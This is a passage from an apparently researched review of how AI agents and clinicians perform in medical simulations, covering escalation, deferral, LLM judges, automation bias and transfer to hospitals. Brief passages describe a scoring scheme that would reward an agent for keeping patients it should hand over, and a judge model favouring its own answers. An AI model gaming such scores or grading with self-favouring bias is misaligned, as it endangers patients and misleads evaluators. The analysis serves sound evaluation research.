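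The agent played each of four cases 60 times. The company, Body Interact, supplied records of 14,691 student attempts for comparison, and one emergency physician played each case once. Body Interact paid the researchers nothing, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of their business school.

| | Low blood sugar, at home | Pneumonia | Stroke and heart failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
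| Agent completed the case | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Students completed the case | 95% | 78% | 94% (stroke), 52% (heart failure) |
| Agent's average time | 177 s | 443 s | about 240 s |
| Students' average time | 285 s | 620 s | about 430 s (stroke), 830 s (heart failure) |
| Physician's time | 263 s | 725 s | 369 s (stroke), ran out of time (heart failure) |
| Agent's diagnosis correct | 97% | 55% | 97% |

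The paper reports the agent's results for stroke and heart failure only in a total that includes pneumonia, so the agent's figures in the last column come from subtraction. The agent completed 95% of its attempts at the three emergency cases, and the students completed 89% of theirs. This comparison favors the students, because almost four in five of their attempts were at the stroke case, which they found easy. If each case counts equally, the students' average completion rate is about 75%.

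The agent was faster partly because a helper program opened the menus for it, while the physician spent most of the heart failure case searching unfamiliar menus. The menus may also explain some of the agent's lead in completing cases, since 93% of the students' failures came from running out of time.

In the pneumonia case, the agent often diagnosed sepsis because it judged that the lung infection had triggered a body-wide reaction. That diagnosis is defensible given the patient's test results, but the simulator accepts only pneumonia, which students chose 94% of the time. The agent usually gave the right treatment, so its 55% score understates how well it handled this patient.

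On the two emergency cases that the physician finished, the agent's tests cost an average of $660, compared with $346 for the physician's, at one American insurer's prices. Meincke and colleagues also say the agent ordered fewer tests than students, but they give no figure for the students' tests. In the emergency cases, the agent carried out only 22% of the recommended conversation steps, while the students carried out 62%. This could matter on a ward, where asking questions may reveal which oxygen scale applies to the example patient.

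### Did confidence track correctness?

At intervals during each case, the researchers asked the model for the probability of each of four candidate diagnoses. These probabilities changed most in the early steps. In the first two steps, 59% of updates moved the probability of the true diagnosis by at least 5 percentage points, compared with 29% in the sixth and seventh.

Meincke and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence was well calibrated, but the paper's evidence doesn't show this. Whenever the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 60%, that diagnosis was its leading answer. This would be true of any model, because the four probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves at most 40% for any other diagnosis. A proper test would group all the answers, right or wrong, by the model's confidence in its leading diagnosis, and the paper doesn't report one.

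A second, only slightly stronger piece of evidence is that the model's uncertainty fell more in runs that ended with the correct diagnosis (by 0.64 bits) than in runs that didn't (by 0.24 bits). For scale, four equally likely diagnoses amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. However, most of the wrong diagnoses came from the pneumonia case, where two of the answers were plausible, and within that case the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The results therefore give a hospital little basis for choosing a confidence level below which an agent should hand over.

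### When did the agent call for help?

The study doesn't count calls for help separately, because calling someone is part of completing each case. The player in the low blood sugar case must give sugar and call an ambulance, and the pneumonia case ends with a handover to a lung specialist. The agent therefore called for help in all 60 runs of the first case and in at least 53 runs of the second. The paper doesn't report whether the agent called at the right moment.

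In one pneumonia run in the Body Interact simulator, the patient had a temperature of 39 °C, a pulse of about 116, rapid breathing and an oxygen saturation of 89%. These signs score at least 8 on NEWS2, enough for an emergency call. The agent gave oxygen, antibiotics and fluids, and notified the specialist at the end. The simulator scored the run as a success, even though the patient's pulse was still dangerously high. Software that can only monitor patients would have to call for help first, but Body Interact gives no credit for an early call.

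### Right diagnosis, missing treatment

In the Clinical Environment Simulator, the emergency department with hidden deadlines for each patient, the agent also has to divide its time between patients. Yuan and colleagues ran ten shifts of twelve patients each. They tested three general-purpose agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Code) with little more than a description of the task. A stronger baseline gave Claude Code a set of clinical tools and a handwritten operating manual. Their own system, Asclepius, builds on that baseline. The table gives average scores out of 5.

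| System | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Where the patient goes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Baseline (Claude Code with tools and manual) | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

Critical actions are the steps on each patient's answer key, such as giving a particular kind of drug. Yuan and colleagues call the difference between the scores for diagnosis (4.39) and critical actions (2.94) an "execution gap". The exact size of the gap means little, because a wrong but defensible diagnosis still gets 4 points, while the score for critical actions depends on how much of the list the agent completes. But the failure behind it is serious, since 19% of the patients whom the baseline diagnosed correctly got no treatment for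 their particular disease.

One patient had advanced bladder cancer, a fever, a fast pulse and signs of a urinary infection that had probably led to sepsis. The baseline dealt with the cancer and the abnormal blood chemistry, then admitted the patient without antibiotics. Another had atrial flutter, an abnormal heart rhythm. The baseline identified it and ordered a blood thinner and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. The pulse rose from 135 to 153 and oxygen saturation fell from 95% to 86%.

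This may be partly because a diagnosis is a single answer, whereas treatment takes several orders. Some of those orders must wait for a bed, a nurse or a test result, and other patients arrive in the meantime.

### Three ways of failing, and three additions

Yuan and colleagues trace the missing treatment to three kinds of failure and measure each one. The manual forbids discharging, admitting or transferring a patient after at most one treatment order, and "drift" is how much the share of patients the agent handles this way rises over the shift. "Incomplete" is the share of correctly diagnosed patients who get no treatment for their disease. "Neglect" is how far the timeliness score of "severe" patients falls below that of other patients.

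Asclepius has one addition aimed at each failure:

- Between shifts, a second agent reads the records and scores of earlier shifts and rewrites the operating manual. Yuan and colleagues ran ten rounds of rewriting and kept the version that scored best.
- A library of treatment plans and doses is available for the agent to consult.
- Three helper agents choose the next patient, work out the diagnosis and look for missing treatments. Each works from a separate, shorter record, so it doesn't have to deal with everything that has happened in the shift.

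| System | Drift: first two hours → last two | Incomplete | Neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 16% → 57% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Baseline and library | 10% → 28% | 14% | 1.10 |
| Baseline and helpers | 13% → 29% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Baseline and rewritten manual | 7% → 39% | 7% | 0.94 |
| Asclepius (all three) | 10% → 12% | 9% | 0.23 |

The counter can't show whether drift occurs because the agent gradually stops following its instructions, as the name suggests, or because it hurries when too many patients are waiting. The library and the helpers each reduced drift more than the rewritten manual did, which is some evidence that forgotten instructions weren't the main problem.

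### How severe patients fell behind

According to Yuan and colleagues, the baseline concentrated on recent and easier patients as the queue grew, while the harder ones waited. Under the simulator's rules, for example, a patient with a severe infection might have a hidden deadline 50 minutes after arrival. The agent spends 10 minutes on an examination and orders a blood test that takes 30, so the result arrives at minute 40. If the agent orders the drug immediately, a nurse can give it by minute 45. If the agent examines a new arrival first, the drug arrives at minute 55, after the patient has started to deteriorate, whereas the same delay would not harm a patient with a mild case.

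The neglect counter is weaker evidence for this account than it seems. Its "severe" patients are the 20 whose care under the baseline the judge rated 2 or lower overall, not those the simulator classes as severe. A group selected for one bad run will tend to do better in the next, even if the system hasn't changed.

That effect probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. It should also have helped the versions with only one addition, but their gaps stayed between 0.94 and 1.10. The published averages imply that timeliness under Asclepius rose from about 2.4 to 3.6 for the 20 "severe" patients, and from about 3.5 to 3.8 for the other 100. So the patients the baseline handled worst seem to have benefited most.

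It is less clear whether they had been waiting in a queue. A patient's timeliness score can't exceed 3 if any critical action is missing, however quickly the agent carried out the others. A patient the agent saw at once but treated incompletely would therefore look neglected. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how the gap changed with the number of patients waiting.

### Which gains held on new patients?

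The agent that rewrote the manual had access to the results of only six of the ten shifts. On the other four, which included 48 patients, Asclepius raised the baseline's score for critical actions from 2.90 to 3.54, its score for timeliness from 3.38 to 3.69, and the average of all four scores from 3.78 to 3.97. Of the reported gains on these four shifts, only the one in critical actions was statistically distinguishable from chance.

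Adding only the rewritten manual to the baseline raised the average score by 0.27 on the shifts used to rewrite it, but by just 0.04 on the unseen shifts. The three helpers, using the original manual, scored 3.97 on the unseen shifts, the same as the complete system, although the complete system did better on critical actions. Each system worked through each shift only once, so the ranking might change if the test were repeated. The counters are available only for all ten shifts together, so they don't show whether neglect also fell on the unseen shifts.

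Asclepius took 118 minutes of real time per shift, compared with 78 for the baseline. Unlike Body Interact, this simulator pauses while the agent decides. Asclepius averaged under two minutes per five-minute turn, so it could probably have kept up with a running clock.

The baseline and Asclepius both used Claude Opus 4.6. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones in these two experiments, including Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest score in Cortico's benchmark. The results probably understate what current agents can do. But the baseline already got most diagnoses right, so more medical knowledge alone may not close the gap in treatment.

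### What does an agent gain by handing over?

An agent in the Clinical Environment Simulator can consult 14 specialists, and each consultation takes between 10 minutes and an hour. The judge sees the request, but none of the four scores measures whether the agent asked the right person at the right time. A consultation improves the agent's scores only if it leads to a better diagnosis, treatment or destination.

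The destination score compares the agent's choice with a list of acceptable ones, such as discharge, admission to a particular service or transfer to an operating room. An agent earns credit for sending the patient to the right place, but not for recognising early that somebody else should take over. The drift counter can even penalise a good handover. It records a violation if an agent transfers a bleeding patient to surgery after a single treatment order, even though the patient may need speed most.

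Suppose an agent diagnoses a deteriorating patient correctly, calls the rapid response team, chooses the right destination and leaves all treatment to the team. It could score 5 for diagnosis, 1 for critical actions, 2 for timeliness and 5 for destination, an average of 3.25. That is below the baseline's 3.80, so tuning an agent to these scores would train it to keep managing patients it should hand over.

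The hospital-efficiency score that Luo and colleagues proposed could reward an agent for handing over one patient and using the time to treat another. To test escalation properly, the simulator would also need a clinician who takes over and whose treatment affects the patient, so that calling the clinician early leads to a better outcome than calling late.

### A language model as the examiner

Body Interact uses fixed rules to determine whether a case is complete, while the Clinical Environment Simulator uses GPT-4.1 to grade each patient's care. When four other models regraded the baseline and Asclepius, Asclepius's gain over the baseline in critical actions ranged from 0.65 to 0.76, close to the 0.73 from GPT-4.1's grades. Its gain in timeliness ranged from 0.52 to 0.72, compared with 0.45 from GPT-4.1's grades. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on using GPT-4.1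 as the grader.

It is weaker evidence that the grades are right. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may miss mistakes that models from its own family also miss. One of the four judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is from a different family than the agent and the simulated patients, and its grades showed the same pattern. But no physician graded the Asclepius runs.

*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that is reliable on facts may be unreliable on safety. The earlier check of this simulator partly did this. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and a human rater, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for diagnosis and 0.86 for both critical actions and timeliness. Yuan and colleagues cite no separate figure for the patient's destination, the score most closely related to handing over.

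Findings from other medical tasks differ on how far such judges can be trusted. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), no standard model agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with one another on all five tasks, but the judges didn't systematically favour their own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.20). Judges in the second study compared two answers, which may leave more room for preference than checking one record against an answer key, as GPT-4.1 does here.

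Language-model judges may be too lenient in assessing how agents handle missing information, the behaviour that matters most for escalation. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations to test whether four models would detect the missing information. Language-model judges rated 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 replies as suitably cautious, while one independent clinician rated 52% that way and another 70%. The sample is small, and most of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, unlike real gaps in a record. Still, a judge with this bias would give too much credit to an agent that continued when it should have asked for information or called someone.

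### Dosing devices with a planned way to stop

Some medical devices already adjust treatment automatically, for example by changing the rate of a fluid infusion as blood pressure changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them, and its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers non-binding advice on designing them. It offers no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it does address how a system should stop, which both agent experiments leave out.

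The guidance recommends a fallback mode, which the device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. If a sensor comes loose, for instance, the device can alert the user and continue the drug at a preset rate. The patient still gets some treatment while someone is on the way, which is safer than abstaining. The device should also display the reason for the fallback, the amount of drug given so far and the recent vital signs. Designers should allow for the time a person needs to react. In Body Interact, an agent that stops halfway through a case runs out of time.

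A device that works as intended can also conceal deterioration. Suppose an automatic infusion raises the example patient's systolic pressure from 98 to 115. Blood pressure now scores 0 on NEWS2, and the total falls from 7 to 5, which no longer triggers an emergency call, although the patient may still be bleeding. The FDA therefore recommends showing staff how much treatment the device is giving and has given, with alarms where necessary, since a rising dose may be the only visible sign that the patient is getting worse.

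Manufacturers can test such a device entirely in software or connect the real device to a simulated patient. The FDA recommends checking the simulated patient against data that wasn't used to build it. It also warns that simulated use may not reveal every mistake people make with automation, such as trusting it too much, and that some of these tests may need to be done during real care. If the instructions rely on a person to recognise danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard.

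## What do clinicians do with the system's advice in simulation?

An escalation protects a patient only if the clinician who answers it judges the case well and has time to act. Deferral methods usually assume that the clinician is reliable, but experiments with real clinicians only partly support this. In one simulation, intensive care doctors stopped most of the plainly dangerous doses that a system recommended. In others, clinicians often followed mistakes that looked plausible. In one of these, they also missed more of the treatment patients needed when the system left a decision to them. None of these experiments tested the call for help itself, because the clinician was already at the bedside or a computer when the advice appeared.

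### Dangerous doses at a simulated bedside

For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the Imperial College researchers put each of 38 physicians in a mock-up room with a manikin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. The physician examined each patient, then chose an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed recommended doses, and the physician made the same choices again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

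The researchers, not a real AI system, wrote the recommendations, and each physician received four safe and two unsafe ones. An unsafe recommendation called for far too much or too little of at least one drug, such as a steep rise in vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and an infected, leaking heart valve.

| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would stop the recommended doses | 29% | 83% |
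| Wanted a senior opinion (40% before any advice) | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the physician's own fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average change in the physician's own noradrenaline dose, per kg of body weight | 0.01 µg/min | 0.08 µg/min |

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, with clinicians rejecting 92% of unsafe advice. It counts as rejections the cases where physicians would have let the dose run but asked for a senior opinion. The researchers assume the senior doctor would probably have stopped the dose, but no senior doctor took part. Physicians let an unsafe dose through in about 13 of 76 trials and asked for help in about 7 of those 13. They asked for help at a similar rate, 57%, across all the unsafe trials, so the requests don't seem to have been concentrated where they were most needed.

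Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a real system made 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe. At these rates, physicians would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 275 safe ones. They might become less suspicious of a system that was usually right, but then they might also stop fewer unsafe doses.

Doctors could reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Unsafe advice shifted their own noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08, although most of them would have stopped the recommended dose. For comparison, among the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data, a first dose differed from the group's average by about 0.04. The doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which is reassuring if a second doctor is available. Junior doctors asked for one more often than senior doctors (70% against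 28%).

After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior doctors, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Nobody switched in the safer direction, though few had accepted the dose to begin with. Two cases are too few to estimate how often colleagues have this effect.

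The simulation's conditions probably made bad advice easier to catch. The physicians had no time pressure and saw one patient at a time. The researchers had told them that nobody had tested the system in live care, and asked them to commit to a dose before they saw the advice. The researchers had also deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme.

### Did explanations help doctors catch the errors?

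Designers often propose explanations as a safeguard, since a doctor who can see why a system recommends a dose might notice a flaw in its reasoning. The Imperial screen showed four kinds at once:

- how much better the system rated this dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that most influenced the recommendation
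- the three most influential examples from the system's training

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of the 19 physicians. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They looked at each kind of explanation 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The physicians also didn't look back at the monitor or chart significantly more often after unsafe advice, which they might have done to check what had gone wrong.

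The experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped anyone catch an unsafe dose, but it doesn't prove that they are useless. Every recommendation came with all four explanations, so there was no group without them for comparison. A doctor may also recognise a wildly excessive dose without reading any reasons.

The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four kinds of explanation had no relation to how much they looked at each. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on ratings, such as *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026), which collected 109 expert evaluations of AI-written explanations of emergency patients' vital signs. Such ratings can guide the design of a display, but they can't establish that it helps doctors make better decisions.

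### Mistakes that look plausible

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

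The share of bad advice was similar in that experiment (30%) and the Imperial study (33%), yet the radiologists followed far more of it. One likely reason is that a wrong category on a mammogram is harder to spot than a vasopressor dose far outside normal practice. The Imperial result may therefore be weak evidence of how clinicians respond to smaller errors, such as an infusion rate that is 30% too high.

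In the experiment closest to ward monitoring, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely remotely monitored patients were to need urgent care (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*). According to *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a news item from AONL, an American association of nurse leaders, accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, and inaccurate ones made it much worse. Nearly all the participants were students, so experienced ward nurses might rely on the system less.

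Training in AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% of each group chose to consult it. Physicians in the group whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

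### Advice that doctors adapt

Bad advice does not always lead to bad decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose the next four hours of treatment for the patients in up to six difficult written cases. The advice came from a model that finds similar past patients and compares how many died under each treatment. Physicians saw it in one of three formats, and each also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment before the study, and a decision counted as "optimal" if no other treatment scored higher.

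| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if the physician had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. No format produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice, although the single recommendation came fairly close.

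To find out how physicians used poor advice, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with four fluid options (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove fluid) and three vasopressor options (none, one or several). If the model recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a doctor who gives that fluid and adds one vasopressor has chosen a neighbouring plan. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice. These neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. The researchers call choosing a neighbouring plan "advice adaptation", and suggest that an unexpected recommendation makes doctors reconsider the case and then move part of the way towards the recommendation.

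This is plausible and fits the shift in noradrenaline doses at Imperial, but the evidence for it is weaker than the name suggests. The rise from 25.5% to 38.8% could be due to chance. There were only six patients, so the benefit of choosing a neighbouring plan may also reflect where the experts' preferred treatments happened to lie on the grid. Only 7 of the 158 physicians who left comments mentioned thinking harder, though 5 of those 7 had seen the single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

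Adapting to the advice can also do harm. Physicians given a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included a good treatment, physicians chose the listed treatments less often (4.1%, down from 15.5%). Recording only whether physicians followed the advice would miss some of these effects.

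### A chatbot that added to the work

Advice also takes time to read and check. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated emergency in which a child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that can occur in diabetes. Doctors have to replace fluid, give insulin and watch the child's potassium closely, all at once. Twelve specialists each led a team, with advice from a chatbot based on GPT-4 that had access to current guidelines and a calculator. The AI did not lead treatment in the simulation, although the paper's subtitle concludes that AI is not ready to do so.

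On a scale from −3 to +3, the specialists rated the chatbot as novel (+1.4) but inefficient (−1.2), undependable (−1.1) and unclear (−1.05). According to Monzani and colleagues, it could recite the guidelines correctly, but somebody had to keep entering precise, timed data. Its answers were long and took little account of the particular child, so they had to be sorted through and verified at the team's busiest moments. The researchers conclude that the chatbot increased the specialists' mental workload.

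That conclusion rests on observation and interviews after each session. The paper reports no workload measurement and no comparison with teams that had no chatbot. It also gives no results for the simulated child, such as how quickly insulin started or whether anyone made a dosing error, so it can't show that the chatbot made care worse. The specialists all belonged to the working group behind Italy's guidelines on this condition, so they had less to gain than most doctors from a chatbot that recites guidelines. A junior doctor alone at night might have rated the chatbot differently. GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, and newer ones connected directly to the patient's record might need less typing.

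Monzani and colleagues write that an AI can't question whether a surprisingly low potassium result comes from a damaged blood sample. This example is wrong because damaged blood cells release potassium, which normally makes the reading too high. The general concern about faulty data is still reasonable.

Even a simple display can make a system harder to use. In *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (2026), 22 intensive care nurses used a monitoring system in a simulated unit. They succeeded at 94% of the tasks that involved the prediction, but at only 45% of attempts to set a severity limit, because the button was hard to see.

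### When the system leaves the decision to the clinician

Simulations of deferral usually assume that a clinician who receives no prediction decides as if there were no system. Brown and colleagues' auditor experiment also relied on this assumption. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it on 259 hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

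Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own treatment, so every case involved three decisions. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, a model estimated the probability of each condition. One group of clinicians saw all the estimates, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong estimate, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only conditions whose estimates the researchers had marked for withholding.

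| | Correct decisions | Gave treatment that wasn't needed | Missed treatment that was needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI shows all its estimates | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI withholds the marked estimates | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates prevented the increase in unneeded treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. For example, if a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the model shows "likely" for heart failure but defers on pneumonia, the doctor may give the diuretic and forget the antibiotic. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians either take a missing estimate to mean the condition is absent or think more readily of the conditions displayed. All the clinicians had ticked a box acknowledging that a deferral expressed no opinion.

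The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians could have missed more in the later ones because they were tired or bored, whatever the screen displayed. Both groups missed about the same amount there. Misses increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that practice may help. But the study was too small to compare these subgroups properly, and the experienced users also differed in age and profession.

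Deferral would probably work less well in a real hospital, because the researchers chose which estimates to hide by looking up the correct diagnoses, and no hospital system can do that.

### Cases that are hard for both

A system that defers when it is unsure sends clinicians the cases it finds hard, and they may find the same cases hard. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients are easy to assess and 20 are hard. The system and the clinicians are each right in 95% of the easy cases. In the hard cases, the system is right 60% of the time and the clinicians 70%. Across all 100 patients, the clinicians are right 90% of the time.

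If the system defers the hard 20% of cases, a simulation that assumes the clinicians' average accuracy of 90% predicts a combined accuracy of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94%. But clinicians get only 70% of the hard cases right, so the true figure is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%, which is no better than ordinary care by clinicians alone. Deferring the hard cases is still the right choice, because the system would get only 60% of them right.

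Several experiments suggest that systems and clinicians struggle with the same cases. Sivaraman and colleagues first tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, where its estimated results were better than those of the original doctors. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Physicians found such cases hard too. Without advice, they chose an optimal treatment less than half the time, and as a group they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient from a list of 14 to 16. The experiment included no easy cases, so it doesn't measure how much worse the physicians did on hard ones.

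More direct evidence comes from general practice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, and doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time. The difference may reflect overreliance, but it could also be due to chance. The 38.8% figure matters more for deferral, because it shows how often a doctor and a system can make the same mistake independently. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and one researcher works for the company that makes the assistant.

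In Jabbour and colleagues' study, too, clinicians without AI were right only 62% of the time on the conditions marked for withholding, where chance would give 50%.

A designer can reduce this problem by training the system on the clinicians' record as well as its own. The antibiotic policy of Boominathan and colleagues learned to make its own decisions where doctors did worst, but its training data included the result of every possible choice. For a deteriorating patient, only the result of the treatment actually given is known. A system that abstains when it is uncertain, as COMPOSER does, does not consider whether the doctor will do better.

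The argument applies more to deferring a decision than to escalating. In the written cases, clinicians had a fixed set of facts, often mostly the same ones the model had. A doctor at the example patient's bedside can press on the abdomen, check the surgical drain for blood, order a scan and phone the surgeon. Even a doctor who is no better than the system at interpreting the vital signs can find out more and do more. Experiments with written cases therefore probably underestimate the value of calling a doctor, provided the doctor arrives in time.

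### How could researchers test a handover?

To test this properly, researchers would need real clinicians and a mix of cases, some that the system would defer and some that it would keep. They would also have to vary the conditions of the handover:

- **Timing:** the system calls at the first abnormal reading, or an hour later, when the patient is worse and has already had treatment.
- **Information:** the clinician gets a bare alarm, an alarm with the readings and the reason for the call, or all of this plus the system's own uncertain recommendation.
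- **Number of patients:** the clinician is looking after one patient or several who may also be getting worse.

Researchers have begun to study what information to give clinicians with a deferred case. In the pilot study for *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), people who received a language model's guidance with the deferred case were more accurate than people without guidance and than the model alone. The guidance helped them reach the right answer even when the model was wrong, the opposite of what happened to the radiologists. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system for medical images that can answer alone, defer, or defer with guidance, and that learns when guidance is likely to help. Learning this seems better than using a fixed rule, because the evidence on showing advice is mixed. Neither study involves patients whose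 condition worsens while the clinician is reading the guidance.

None of the experiments with clinicians described here varied the timing of a handover or the number of patients needing attention at once, and no other published study appears to have done so. Simulation tests are rare in general. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, found that only one of 20 studies had tested a system in simulation before live use, and that study had 14 physicians read written cases.

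Cost is a likely reason. Two timings, three kinds of message, two patient loads and two kinds of case make 24 combinations, so the 228 trials in the Imperial study would provide fewer than ten for each. Pooling the trials to compare early calls with late ones would give 114 of each, but a difference of less than about ten percentage points would still be hard to distinguish from chance. Having clinicians work remotely in a simulator like the Clinical Environment Simulator might be cheaper. An agent could monitor the simulator's twelve patients and page the clinician, while researchers measured how long each patient waited and what the clinician did.

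## How far do simulated results carry over to real hospitals?

Several hospitals that have used deterioration alerts on real patients report fewer deaths. But these systems only notify staff, and the published tests before their use relied on past records, not on simulated patients who respond to treatment. The hospital results are therefore fairly good evidence that a well-organised alert can help, but much weaker evidence about the policies and agents that researchers have tested in simulators.

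### What has to hold for a result to transfer

Suppose an agent in a simulator escalates the example patient's case within an hour, and the patient survives. The same agent would help a real patient only if every condition in this table held.

| Condition | How it could fail for the example patient |
| --- | --- |
| Realistic physiology | The simulated patient stays stable until a deadline, but the real one bleeds faster, so the call comes too late. |
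| Realistic records | The simulator supplies complete readings every hour. On the ward, a nurse enters them an hour late and leaves out the oxygen saturation. |
| A valid reference action | The answer key counts waiting as correct because the doctor in the original case waited, and that doctor was wrong. |
| A clinician who responds | The page reaches a doctor who is in the middle of an operation. |
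| A benefit to the patient | The team arrives quickly, but another doctor had already started the same treatment. |

Small losses at each step can add up to a large one. In an invented example, 100 patients deteriorate. A system that escalated for 90 of them in simulation escalates for only 75 on a real ward, where readings are late or missing. A clinician arrives in time for 50 of the 75. Thirty of those 50 were already getting the right treatment, and earlier treatment saves 2 of the other 20. If the later numbers rose in proportion, raising the system's sensitivity in simulation from 90% to 95% would save about 0.1 more lives, whereas getting a clinician to all 75 patients in time would save 1 more.

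### Judging past doctors in hindsight

Replaying old cases gives researchers real physiology and real records, but they still need a reference action for each moment to score the system against. The easiest choice is whatever the clinicians did at the time. This is a particularly poor reference for escalation because staff often fail to escalate, so a system would lose marks for calling for help when staff should have called but didn't.

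In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) cut 94 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, into half-hour windows and asked five senior intensive care physicians to judge the care in hindsight. At least two physicians independently labelled each sampled window after reading the whole stay. The researchers dropped the windows on which the physicians disagreed, which left 930. For each window, a system under test sees only what was in the record up to that point.

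The physicians rated 72% of 2,196 recorded treatments as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5% as potentially harmful. One window in ten contained at least one potentially harmful treatment. An agent that copied the doctors exactly would score perfectly against the record while repeating every potentially harmful treatment. The researchers chose busy periods, so the rate of such treatments may be lower in quiet hours.

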